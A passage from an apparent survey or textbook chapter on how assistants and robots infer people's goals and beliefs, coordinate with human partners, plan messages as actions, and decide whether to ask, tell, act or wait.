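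Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot support this. They describe a person by a pair: a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. Her policy is π = p(R). They give the observer perfect knowledge of π, so that further observation has nothing to add. Any reward at all is then compatible with her behaviour, because some planner turns it into π. Here are four accounts of the user who is always late:

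- She wants to be on time and underestimates travel.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and acts this way regardless.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option available.

All four predict every booking she will ever make. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for the simplest account favours the last three, even though they look contrived. Measured by the length of the shortest program that describes them, they are among the simplest pairs that fit, since a few lines of code can build each one from π. The pair (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the opposite and plans exactly backwards, is also about as simple as (p, R).

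They also conjecture that any account people would call reasonable is much more complex. As support, they point out that such an account must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures.

People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions they did not get from observation. A designer could give the agent one such assumption, for example that if the user apologises for being late, the lateness was a mistake.

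An agent that only has to predict what she will do doesn't need to choose among the four accounts, because they all lead to the same predictions. A complete policy would even include her answer to every message the assistant might send. So an agent could have a perfect model of her responses without knowing what she wants. It would know how to get her to say yes, but not whether saying yes is good for her. The choice of account matters when the assistant acts on her behalf. If the first is right, it should leave gaps between meetings, and if the second is right, it should leave her diary alone.

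An agent can also do more than watch. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with fixed but unknown probabilities. An observer sees her choices and not the outcomes. Suppose she recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time will then seem to her to work

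0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

of the time. Her choices will look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose option really does work 70% of the time, however long the observer watches.

A user with confirmation bias is different because the more confident she is in an option, the more of its failures she explains away. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can expose this bias by making her favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user then gives it up, while a confident, biased one keeps choosing it. The proof covers idealised users, and to run the test an assistant would have to sabotage the person it works for. Some fixed distortions stay hidden even then. But a real assistant can ask its user, and it often sees how her choices turned out, which the proof rules out.

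### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Any model of how people's goals lead to their actions will be imperfect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for the standard models, small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred goals. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way.

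Their first result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. With β = 2, a user who prefers mornings by 0.01 picks the morning 50.5% of the time, and a user with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time. An observer with slightly wrong data can easily confuse the two, even though their rewards are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale. The example also suggests some caution about the result, because the scale doesn't measure how much is at stake, and an assistant that gets this user's preference backwards leaves her only 0.01 worse off.

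The other results are more serious. An agent has to assume how much a person discounts the future and what she expects her actions to lead to. Any error in either assumption, however small, can make the inferred reward wrong by about 0.5 or more, which Skalse and Abate call very large. As an example of the second kind of error, suppose the user books calls with a client at six in the evening because she thinks he is in New York, but he has moved to Berlin. An assistant that assumes she knows he has moved will infer that she likes working in the evening. To avoid this error, it needs a separate record of her beliefs.

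A wrong β is harmless in this sense, since it rescales the inferred reward without changing the order of her preferences. But the theorem assumes an observer who knows her whole policy. When the observer has seen only a move or two, β still matters, as in the table above, where it made the difference between 0.62 and 0.88. An assistant that assumes β = 2 for a user whose true value is 0.5 will favor the right conclusion but be far too confident in it. After two moves, it will be 98% sure when it should be 73% sure.

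All these theorems are about the worst case, and inferring rewards from behaviour can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. In their longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which the error in the inferred reward shrank as the behavioural model improved. They add that the inferred reward must match a person's real intentions if the agent is to act on what she wants, but not if it only helps a machine imitate her.

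### Learning to work with strangers

Another approach is to train an agent to work with people without giving it a theory of what they want. Much of the evidence comes from a cooperative video game called Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, fill pots with onions, deliver soups for a joint score and get in each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Carroll and colleagues, made the game a standard test of how agents work with people. Carroll and colleagues also published recordings of human pairs playing, and researchers still train programs to imitate those players and use the programs as stand-ins for people.

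These stand-ins only predict what a person will do next. They learn this from people playing with other people, so they may be poor guides to how people react to a machine that plays differently. The section on language-model agents covers how faithful simulated users can be.

An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself develops habits that other partners don't share, so it often does badly with them. *NestRL* (2026) paired nine agents from separate training runs and found that even agents that had settled on the same recipe could fail to cook it together. Designers usually address this by training an agent with a varied set of artificial partners.

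Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well. They first trained a set of partners across many computer-generated kitchens, keeping early and half-trained versions so that some partners would be clumsy. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them and to predict the next state of the game as it played. The next state depends on what the partner does, so to predict well the agent had to pick up on the partner's behaviour, without being given categories for describing partners.

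Seventy-three people recruited online each played with this agent and five others, in kitchens new to it. It scored significantly higher than all five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The researchers could also read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered performance, but they measured this in games between programs. The study is therefore better evidence for the training method as a whole than for the value of the implicit partner model when the agent plays with people.

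Smaller studies support this. In the *NestRL* user study, 25 people working with the agent completed deliveries in 79.6% of episodes, more than with the strongest rival agent, and the rate rose as the agent adapted to each person. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports joint scores with people 22–47% above those of an earlier method. Both studies compared the researchers' own agent with other artificial agents.

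There are also signs that modelling a partner has limits. In a study with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which it attributes to variation in the participants' experience of the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners into strategy types learned in training and adapts to the type it detects, but it claims success only with partners whose strategies resemble those types. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested a similar system with artificial partners and found one kitchen where an agent without separate strategies did better, so modelling a partner is not always worthwhile.

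### Whether language models use what they infer

Language models start with a good deal of knowledge about people. Researchers test their theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, with questions about short stories. In a typical story, a woman puts her keys in a drawer, a colleague moves them while she is out, and the model has to say where she will look. According to Mirsky and colleagues, language models have succeeded at such tasks, but the results still depend on how the task is worded, and a good score does not show that a model can keep track of a person's beliefs and goals through a long interaction.

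An agent can also answer correctly about someone's beliefs and still act in a way that doesn't fit them. An assistant may answer correctly that the colleague hasn't heard about the new time, and then send him an agenda that assumes he has. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting a partner, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting to one. Goel and colleagues measure this failure as the "belief-action gap", the share of an agent's decisions in which it has correctly identified what its partner is doing and still chooses, or continues, something that doesn't fit.

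They traced part of the gap to timing. Their agents carry out skills that take many steps, such as fetching ingredients. If the partner switches to another job halfway through, an agent may register the switch but still finish its old job. They added a small program, separate from the language model, that keeps a probability for each skill the partner might be using. The program computes how likely the partner's latest moves would be if the partner were using the most probable skill. If the moves are very unlikely, and that skill's probability had been high and stable, the program interrupts the agent and has the language model plan again.

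In Overcooked this greatly narrowed the gap. It did not clearly raise the score, since simpler rules that replanned at every opportunity could score about as high. Those rules replanned more than 100 times per game, and the paper reports a tenfold reduction in one place and a roughly hundredfold reduction in another. The partners were other programs. The method also estimates a partner's actions from what the agent would do in the same position, which is a questionable guide to people with different habits.

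### Explicit or learned models

In Zhang's agent, the model of a person is spread through a neural network that learned whatever helped it predict the game, whereas Goel's agent keeps its model as a short list of probabilities that anyone can read.

Explicit models are easier to correct. If the assistant has written down "keeps Friday mornings free, inferred from two moved meetings", the user can tell it that the meetings were moved because of a dentist appointment. The explicit record that Mirsky and colleagues propose would also make contradictions visible. An explicit model can also include reasons, which the assistant can use when it considers a step it has never taken before. But a designer has to decide what the model can express. A list of partner skills, for example, cannot record that a partner is teasing the agent. Skalse and Abate's theorems also apply to anyone who writes down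 a rule of behaviour and infers goals from it.

Learned models have the stronger results with real people so far, and they don't depend on a designer's guess about which traits matter. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research programme from Meta, proposes that agents learn a "mental world model" of their users much as they learn about the physical world. Learning does not remove the difficulty about goals and biases, though, because the assumptions are still there in the training data and the training objective, where they are harder to find. The agent in Zhang's training also didn't have to learn that somebody might want something else, because its partners were programs playing for the same score.

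The comparison is not yet fair, because none of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested with people kept a readable record of its partner, and Goel and colleagues did not test theirs with people. On present evidence, a learned model suits quick, repeated interactions where both sides want the same thing and a mistake loses one soup. When an assistant reschedules a person's week, her ability to correct it is worth some loss of predictive accuracy, because many of its errors will be about what she wants, and she can point them out.

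## Messages and human decisions as steps in a plan

An agent with a model of a person's goals and beliefs can predict what a message will change. To choose between sending a message and doing physical work, it also has to describe both in the same form. Symbolic planners describe every action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and its effects, which hold afterwards. They then search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. The calendar assistant's planning model already describes moving a meeting this way, but the preconditions and effects of asking or telling somebody something are less obvious.

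### Requests and statements as actions

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, worked out an answer. They built on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had argued that people perform actions by speaking, such as requesting, warning or apologising. Cohen and Perrault wrote two of these actions as operators, the planner's name for action descriptions:

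| | REQUEST (speaker, hearer, act) | INFORM (speaker, hearer, proposition) |
|---|---|---|
| "Can do" precondition | The speaker believes that the hearer can do the act | The speaker believes the proposition |
| "Want" precondition | The speaker believes that she wants to make this request | The speaker believes that she wants to make this statement |
| Effect | The hearer believes that the speaker believes that she wants him to do the act | The hearer believes that the speaker believes the proposition |

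Every action in their system has a "want" precondition, because an agent has to want to do what it does. The speaker's own actions meet this condition as soon as they are in her plan. If her plan includes an action by somebody else, she may have to make that person want to do it.

Both effects change only what the hearer believes about the speaker. He may understand a request and still refuse it, or understand a statement and disbelieve it. Cohen and Perrault therefore add two bridging steps. In CAUSE-TO-WANT, the hearer comes to want to do the act if he believes that the speaker wants him to do it and that he can. In CONVINCE, he comes to believe the proposition if he believes that the speaker believes it.

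Suppose the calendar assistant has moved the review to Friday and needs a room, which only the colleague can book. The planner works backwards from the goal. The colleague can achieve it by booking the room, but he has to be able to do so and want to. He doesn't want to yet, so the planner adds CAUSE-TO-WANT, and then a REQUEST to satisfy its first condition. If he wrongly thinks his booking rights have expired, the second condition of CAUSE-TO-WANT fails, and the planner can add an INFORM and a CONVINCE to correct him. The finished plan is to tell him that his rights are still valid and ask him to book the room.

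If the hearer already intends to book the room, his "want" precondition holds and the planner doesn't add a request. Searle had a separate rule that a request requires that it not be obvious the hearer will do the act anyway. Cohen and Perrault get the same result from ordinary planning, because a planner adds no steps to achieve what is already true.

A question is a request to inform. To ask the colleague which room he booked, the assistant must believe that he knows, although it doesn't know the answer itself. Cohen and Perrault separate two beliefs that are easy to mix up:

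colleague believes: ∃x (the room is x)

∃x: colleague believes (the room is x)

It is worth asking him only in the second case, where he has a belief about which room it is, because in the first he believes only that there is a room.

Beliefs about beliefs can have several levels. Two are enough for a disagreement, in which one person believes that the other believes something false. A successful liar needs three, since he believes one thing and believes that his listener believes that he believes the opposite. A listener who suspects the lie needs four levels.

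Another problem arises with go-betweens, such as an assistant whose user says of a colleague, "ask him which room he booked". In Cohen and Perrault's first version, a speaker had to know in advance what the go-between thought about the third person's knowledge. They removed this requirement by having the planner check abilities against its own beliefs. They also observe that someone who receives a request can usually infer that the speaker thinks they can do it. The assistant therefore learns from the user's request that the colleague probably knows the room.

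The bridging steps are the weakest part of the theory. Cohen and Perrault admit that CAUSE-TO-WANT trivialises how people come to want things. They also point out that, under CONVINCE, someone who lies successfully can come to believe the lie because the listener now seems to believe it. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* describes a stricter alternative, in which the hearer accepts a belief as a separate step, and only if no evidence contradicts it and the speaker is a reliable source on the subject.

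### Actions that only some people see

People also learn by watching, and they miss things that happen while they are away. Epistemic planning deals with this by planning over what each party knows as well as over the physical facts. A state is a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be. A person knows a fact if it is true in every world she considers possible. An action is a set of events, one of which really happens, while the others are things that she thinks might have happened. The planner combines each world with the events possible in it to get the next state:

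s′ = s ⊗ a

The person can tell which of the events occurred if she is watching, but still considers them all possible if she is elsewhere.

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) applies this method to a human and a robot putting cubes into boxes. A red cube is on the main table, next to two opaque boxes, and a white cube is on another table. Cubes from different tables must go into different boxes, but either box can be used for either table. While the human goes to fetch the white cube, the robot puts the red one into box 1.

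| Moment | Where the red cube might be, as far as she knows | Possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Before she leaves | Main table | 1 |
| She walks to the other table | Main table, or the robot's hand | 2 |
| She picks up the white cube | Main table, the robot's hand, box 1 or box 2 | 4 |
| She comes back and looks | Box 1 or box 2 | 2 |
| The robot says that box 2 is empty | Box 1 | 1 |

The robot knows where the cube is throughout, and the person knows that it does, so it makes sense for her to ask. The robot's plan covers both the case where she asks and the case where she waits and the robot speaks first.

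Sometimes no message is necessary. If the boxes are transparent, she can see where the red cube is. If the main table also had a yellow cube, the robot could wait until she returned to put it into box 1 in front of her. She could then work out where the red cube was, since cubes from the same table belong together.

Many epistemic planners require a designer to specify how each action changes everyone's beliefs. Shekhar and colleagues' planner infers much of this from who was present and which facts are visible. It also accounts for the possibility that the human mispredicts the robot's progress because her model of the robot contains false beliefs.

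### Whether the message arrived

A spoken message is also an action, and the listener can miss it. Cohen and Perrault set this problem aside, along with the general need for people to observe whether their actions have worked.

*Deliberative Communication for Human-Agent Interaction* (Sabu, Renoux and Saffiotti, 2024) introduced the term "deliberative communication" for reasoning, before and during communication, about what a communicative action will achieve. This reasoning covers what to communicate, how and when. In one example, a robot and a human are placing parts on a board, and the robot notices that one part is defective.

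- **What** is the content, chosen in light of what the robot knows about the person and the situation. Here it is that this part is defective.
- **How** includes the medium, such as speech, a screen or a gesture, and how expressive the message is within that medium.
- **When** includes noticing that there is a need to communicate and then picking the moment, such as when she turns toward the screen.

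In a follow-up paper, Sabu, Renoux and colleagues (2025), in *First the action has to be perceived for communication to take place*, add the condition in the title. A communicative action changes the person's beliefs only if she perceives it. The robot's own beliefs change according to whether it thinks she did. Suppose it says out loud that the part is defective, in a noisy workshop:

| Case | Did she perceive it? | Does the robot believe that she did? | What follows |
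|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | She knows about the part, and the robot rightly expects her to replace it |
| 2 | Yes | No | She knows, but the robot may tell her again and annoy her |
| 3 | No | Yes | She doesn't know, and the robot waits for a replacement that never comes or carries on as if she knew |
| 4 | No | No | She doesn't know, and the robot can try again, perhaps in another way |

Needless repetition comes from case 2 and endless waiting from case 3. A designer can't avoid both by choosing a fixed assumption, because a robot that always assumes people heard it will sometimes wait forever, and one that always assumes they didn't will repeat itself needlessly. Endless waiting was also the problem with the early Electric Elves agents.

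The robot could check afterwards whether the defective part is still on the board. If it is still there a minute later, perhaps she didn't hear, or she may have heard and decided to finish something else first, which Sabu and colleagues call a delayed after-effect. The robot can also reduce the risk beforehand by moving the part to a place they have agreed means "defective". Noise doesn't matter then, and she can find the part there later even if she didn't see the robot move it.

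Sabu and colleagues describe their model as "pre-theoretical" and report no implementation or experiment. The model also treats the robot's belief as either true or false. A robot that estimated a 70% chance that she heard could weigh making another announcement against the consequences of staying silent, as the next section explains.

### Planning for both parties

A message often matters because of what the person will do next, so the planner has to represent her actions too. HATP, introduced earlier, plans steps for both the robot and the person. *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities* (Montreuil, Clodic and Alami) describes how HATP splits a task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain, a method called hierarchical task network planning. HATP then gives each party a timeline of actions.

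HATP scores a plan P by adding up the costs of its actions and a penalty for each "social rule" that it breaks:

S(P) = Σ cost(a) + Σ penalty(r)

where a runs over the actions in the plan, r runs over the rules it breaks, and lower scores are better. An action's cost depends on who does it, so a plan scores worse if it gives someone a job he dislikes. The social rules penalise:

- undesirable states, such as the robot holding food and a cleaning product at the same time
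- awkward sequences, such as the robot putting something down just before the person has to pick it up
- poor ways of carrying out a task, unless nothing else works
- an uneven division of effort
- too many points at which the parties have to synchronise
- plan outlines that are too complicated for the person to follow.

In Montreuil and colleagues' example, Bob is on the sofa and wants a drink. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on a table. SHOP2, an existing planner, used the same action costs as HATP but without the social penalties. The best plan it found in 30 seconds had Bob taking part in several jobs without finishing any, and the robot leaving the bottle on the sofa for him to pick up. HATP searched all the possibilities in about 16.5 seconds, and its plan had Bob fetch the glass while the robot did almost everything involving the bottle.

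The comparison shows that the penalties change the plan in the intended direction, but it used one simulated scene, and the researchers themselves judged which plan was better. HATP was not running on a robot at that stage.

The robot is supposed to propose its plan and wait for the person to approve it. If Bob says that he will get the glass and the robot should bring the bottle, HATP plans the rest around that division, which took 3.9 seconds in this example. But Bob may agree to the plan and then do something else, and HATP's plan doesn't allow for that.

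### Human choices as branches

*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes HATP/EHDA, a planner that extends HATP by emulating the human's decisions and actions. The robot keeps two task networks, one for itself and one for the person. The planner alternates turns between them, choosing the action on the robot's turn and creating a branch on the person's turn for each action she might take given her task and beliefs. The resulting tree counts as a solution only if every branch reaches the goal.

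Sadigh's car planned around a single predicted response, whereas HATP/EHDA plans for every human choice its model allows, without needing estimates of how likely each one is.

The first version assumed that both parties always knew everything either of them did. Favier and colleagues replaced this assumption with rules about observation. Each relevant fact belongs to a place and is labelled either "observable" or "inferrable". A person learns an observable fact by being in the right place. She learns an inferrable fact only by doing or watching the action that causes it, or by being told. If a robot puts sugar in someone's coffee while he is looking away and then pushes the cup closer, he can see that the cup has moved but not that it contains sugar.

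Their main example is cooking pasta. The robot can switch on the stove and salt the water. The human can fetch the pasta and put it in the pot, but only once the stove is on and the water is salted. The stove is observable and the salt is inferrable. At the start, both are in the kitchen and the pasta is in another room. On the branch where the human sets off first, the search goes like this:

| Step | What is true afterwards | What she believes afterwards |
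|---|---|---|
| She goes to the other room | Stove off, no salt | Stove off, no salt |
| She picks up the pasta while the robot switches on the stove and salts the water | Stove on, salt in | Stove off, no salt |
| She returns to the kitchen | Stove on, salt in | Stove on, no salt |
| The robot tells her that the water is salted | Stove on, salt in | Stove on, salt in |
| She adds the pasta | Pasta in the pot | Pasta in the pot |

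The planner inserts the message after her return, when it compares the actions she believes she can take with those she can actually take. She believes she has to wait for salt, but she could add the pasta now. Favier and colleagues call a false belief relevant if it changes her available actions or their effects. Without a message, she would wait for the robot to add the salt, and the robot would have nothing left to do.

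To choose the message, the planner lists every fact she is wrong about and creates a possible message for each. It tries each message alone, then combinations of two, and so on, until her remaining mistakes no longer matter. Here one message is enough. The robot doesn't mention the stove because she has already seen that it is on.

Other branches need no message. If the robot goes first, it can salt the water before she leaves, so she sees it happen. In another version, the pasta is already in the kitchen, but she believes it is in the other room. The old planner sent her to fetch it, while the new one predicts that she will notice it before she goes. *Task Planning for a Collaborative Robot* (Favier, 2023) lists another remedy, delaying an action that she would otherwise miss. The robot could wait to add the salt until she comes back.

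Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for sending messages is short-sighted. It corrects a relevant false belief immediately, without checking whether the belief would harm the joint task. Their planner also gives the human one definite belief, that there is no salt. A real cook might suspect that the robot had salted the water while she was out, and ask. The epistemic planner for the cubes allows for this, because it tracks what the human thinks might have happened.

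### What the tests measured

Favier and colleagues compared their planner with the older version on the pasta task and on a task where a human and a robot fill boxes with balls. They used 512 starting situations for each task, and in 448 of these the human and the robot began with different beliefs.

| Task | Old planner: usable plan | New planner: usable plan | New plans with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
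| Pasta | 18.6% | 100% | 54.9% |
| Boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 68.8% |

The old planner always succeeded when the two parties' beliefs matched, but when they differed, it succeeded in only about 7% of the pasta situations and 14% of the box situations. In most failures, its plan contained an action that was impossible in reality or according to one party's beliefs. In the rest, both parties got stuck, for example because the human was waiting for salt that was already in the water.

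The new planner achieved this without having the robot talk constantly. Beliefs differed at the start in 87.5% of the situations, but only about 62% of the plans included a message, because the human could often see what she needed to know.

These tests used only a simulated human, though, and the same observation rules determined both what that human believed and whether the plan worked. The 100% result therefore shows that the method is consistent with its own model of people, but not how often a real cook would notice that the stove is on.

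Studies with people have tested a related planner that lets the person and the robot act at the same time. Favier and Alami (2024), in *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action*, start from the observation that people often want to choose what they do and how. At each step, the person can begin an action and have the robot adapt to it, let the robot begin, or stay passive while the robot works alone. *Planning Concurrent Actions and Decisions in Human-Robot Joint Action Context* reports brief results from a user study in a simulated block-stacking task and concludes that the robot's behaviour complied with people's choices.

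Shekhar and colleagues report that, in user tests of this approach, the robot could adapt to human behaviour it could not predict with certainty. The tests did not cover epistemic reasoning, which the team was still evaluating in 2024. These studies support giving people a free choice at each step, but they don't show whether people find the planned messages useful or would rather the robot kept quiet.

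### When people don't comply

A plan can depend on a request that a person hears and understands but ignores. The 2025 model by Sabu and colleagues assumes that people always comply, an assumption they intend to relax. This matters because silence after a request could mean that the person didn't hear it or doesn't want to do it. Repeating the request louder helps only if the person didn't hear it.

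In *Planning Interactions as an Event Handling Solution*, Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà show how much a plan can depend on this assumption. Their planner tracks each party's motivation, knowledge and capacity. If one of these drops, the planner can add a step to motivate the person, share knowledge, help or ask for help. In one of three simulated cases, a human and a robot have four actions each, and the human gets distracted. The planner gives all eight actions to the robot if it can't add such steps, but when it can, it has the robot motivate the human, who then does her four actions.

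The improvement depends on the planner's rule that the "motivate" step resets the human's motivation cost to zero. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues assume every interaction works and leave failed ones to future work. If a real person stayed distracted, the plan would assign her four actions she wasn't going to do.

HATP/EHDA can handle some non-compliance because it plans a branch for each choice in the human model. In one branch of the cube task, the human does nothing when she returns, and the robot gives her the information she lacks. But Favier and colleagues assume that the human is cooperative and rational. If only the human can bring the pasta and she never does, telling her about the salt will not get the meal cooked. If the model included her refusal, the planner could not find a solution that works on every branch, so the modeller has to leave the refusal out or give the robot another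 way to finish.

An agent can also model what makes a person more or less likely to act. Brännström, Kampik and Nieves, in *Towards Human-Aware Epistemic Planning For Promoting Behavior-Change*, designed a planner for a virtual school cafeteria where autistic children can practise social situations. The agent can't make a child join the queue. It can only change the noise, the crowd or the guidance on screen and see what the child does. The planner estimates the child's intention to do something as

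BI = w₁ · A + w₂ · SN + w₃ · PBC

where A is the child's attitude to what will happen, SN is the influence of what other people think, PBC is how much control the child feels, and the weights w depend on the activity.

In the paper's invented example, a 13-year-old called John scores −3 for attitude because he expects a crowd, −4 for social influence because people may look at him, and +6 for control because he trusts his teacher to guide him. With equal weights of 1, the total is −1. (The paper prints −9, which doesn't follow from those scores.) If the agent removed the onlookers, bringing the second score to zero, the total would rise to +3. The agent can use the formula to anticipate that John may not go along with its plan and to find changes that might make him more willing. Getting someone to act by adjusting his surroundings raises the questions covered in the section on manipulation.

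Brännström and colleagues based their model on interviews with psychologists and special education teachers. Its numbers can be no more accurate than the agent's estimate of what a particular child fears, which the agent has to infer from the child's behaviour.

### Writing the model and searching it

All these planners need people to write their models. For HATP/EHDA, someone has to specify both parties' tasks and starting beliefs, the places, and whether each fact is observable. Favier and colleagues still had to handle some changes by hand, such as a cup changing rooms when someone carries it.

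Small omissions can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose the human is standing in the kitchen and wrongly believes that the pasta is there too. She can see that it isn't, but the planner has no fact "the pasta is not in the kitchen" for her to observe. Her false belief therefore stays in the plan, and the robot tells her where the pasta is, which only adds an unnecessary sentence. The opposite mistake could be worse, because if the model labels the stove as observable and she doesn't look at it, the robot will say nothing when she needs to be told.

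The search also grows quickly, particularly when the robot can do several things out of the human's sight. Shekhar and colleagues estimate the work in the worst case as

O(b · mᴷ)

where m is the number of choices the robot has at each unseen step, K is the largest number of steps it can take before they meet again, and b is the number of choices the human has when they are together. With three choices per step, two unseen steps allow 9 sequences and four allow 81. Their results with opaque boxes show what this means in practice:

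| Cubes | Largest number of unseen steps | Most possible worlds in a state | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |

The planner, a Python prototype, took three and a half hours to compute its policy, but it did this in advance, so nobody had to wait. Faster code would help, but each extra step the person doesn't see still multiplies the possibilities. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for short, face-to-face interactions. A calendar assistant would be a much harder case, because it does nearly all its work while its user isn't looking.

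## Choosing whether to ask, tell, act or wait

Most of the planners in the last section add a message whenever the plan would fail without it. An agent that works with a busy person must also decide whether a message is worth the interruption, and what to do if no answer comes. It can use decision theory to handle both, scoring messages the same way as other actions.

The calendar assistant from earlier can move the Thursday review, ask the user first, or leave the review alone. Suppose a move she wants is worth 10, and a move she doesn't want is worth −20 because someone has to undo it and apologise to the colleague. Asking subtracts 1 for the attention it takes, and leaving the review alone is worth 0. Let p be the probability that she wants the move, and assume she always answers at once and truthfully.

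| Option | Expected value | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the review now | 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 | 4 |
| Ask, and move it if she says yes | 10p − 1 | 7 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.95. Below that range it should leave the review alone, and above it, it should move the review without asking. If the assistant had no way to ask, it should move the review whenever p is above two-thirds.

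The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts:

VoI = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U(a) | o] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

where o runs over the possible answers and a over the actions. At p = 0.8 the assistant expects 8 if it can learn her answer for free and 4 if it can't, so the answer is worth 4. It should ask if the question costs less than that. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

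The value of a question depends on how much the answer helps the assistant choose what to do, which isn't the same as how much uncertainty it settles. The assistant is most uncertain at p = 0.5, where asking beats the next best option by 4. The advantage is largest, about 5.7, at p = 2/3, because there the assistant has no good way to choose between moving the review and leaving it. The assistant might have no idea whether she likes client meetings in blue or green, but asking is worth nothing here because it would do the same either way.

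### The same wish, different replies

Few people answer every question at once and truthfully. Here is what happens at p = 0.8 as the user's replies change:

| How she responds | What the assistant does after silence | Value of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers truthfully | – | 7 | Ask |
| Gives a wrong answer one time in ten | – | 5.8 | Ask |
| Ignores half the questions | Leaves the review alone | 3 | Move it now (4) |
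| Ignores half the questions | Moves the review | 5 | Ask |
| Always answers if she objects, half the time if she doesn't | Moves the review | 7 | Ask |

If one reply in ten is wrong, the assistant makes a wanted move with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and an unwanted one with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so asking is worth 7.2 − 0.4 − 1 = 5.8. If she instead ignores half the questions and the assistant treats silence as a reason to wait, only half of the wanted moves happen. The value of asking falls to 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3, and the assistant does better by moving the review without saying anything.

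That result depends on what the assistant does if she doesn't reply. If her silence has nothing to do with her wishes, p stays at 0.8 and the assistant can go ahead, which makes asking worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 5. These figures leave out any loss from waiting for a reply. Silence can also be informative, as in the last row, where she always speaks up when she objects, so the assistant can take silence as consent.

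Her chance of wanting the move is 0.8 in every row. Even an assistant that knows this number exactly can't tell whether to ask unless it also knows how she will respond.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

In 1999 Horvitz reduced this kind of comparison to a rule an office program could use. He considers four outcomes, in which the agent acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal the action would serve or doesn't. If the expected values of acting and not acting are plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, each is a straight line, and the agent acts when the probability is above the point where they cross. Adding a third line for asking the user typically produces two thresholds. The agent does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

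If a wanted move gains G, an unwanted one costs L and a question costs c, the thresholds in the calendar example are

c / G and 1 − c / L

which gives 0.1 and 0.95. They shift with the situation. If the user is giving a presentation and a question costs 5, the assistant should ask only when p is between 0.5 and 0.75, so at 0.8 it should move the review. Above a cost of about 6.7, there is no value of p at which it should ask. Horvitz gives examples of his own. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A bigger screen lowers it, because an unwanted window covers less of what she is reading. So does being in a hurry, because then it matters more if the agent fails to help.

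LookOut, his add-on for Outlook, estimated the probability with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Users could set either the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds. If a user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then withdrew the question with an apology. Horvitz also collected timing data from several users and found that the longer an email was, the longer they spent on it before they were ready for help with scheduling, up to a plateau. LookOut used this to time its offers. He doesn't report a comparison with a simpler rule, so the paper doesn't establish how much the method helped.

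Horvitz scores dialogue with two numbers, one for when the user has the goal and one for when she doesn't. Those numbers must already account for the chance that she doesn't answer or answers wrongly. That is reasonable for a question on a screen she is already looking at, but an agent can't use these scores to decide what to do while a reply is overdue.

### When the reply is late

The designers of Electric Elves had to solve that problem. Scerri and colleagues call the sequences of steps that their later agents compared transfer-of-control strategies. They write H(5)A for the old rule, in which the human has five minutes to decide and the agent then decides alone. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, a strategy of this kind with time limit T has the expected value

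EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_A − W(T)]

where P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost to everyone of having no decision by time t.

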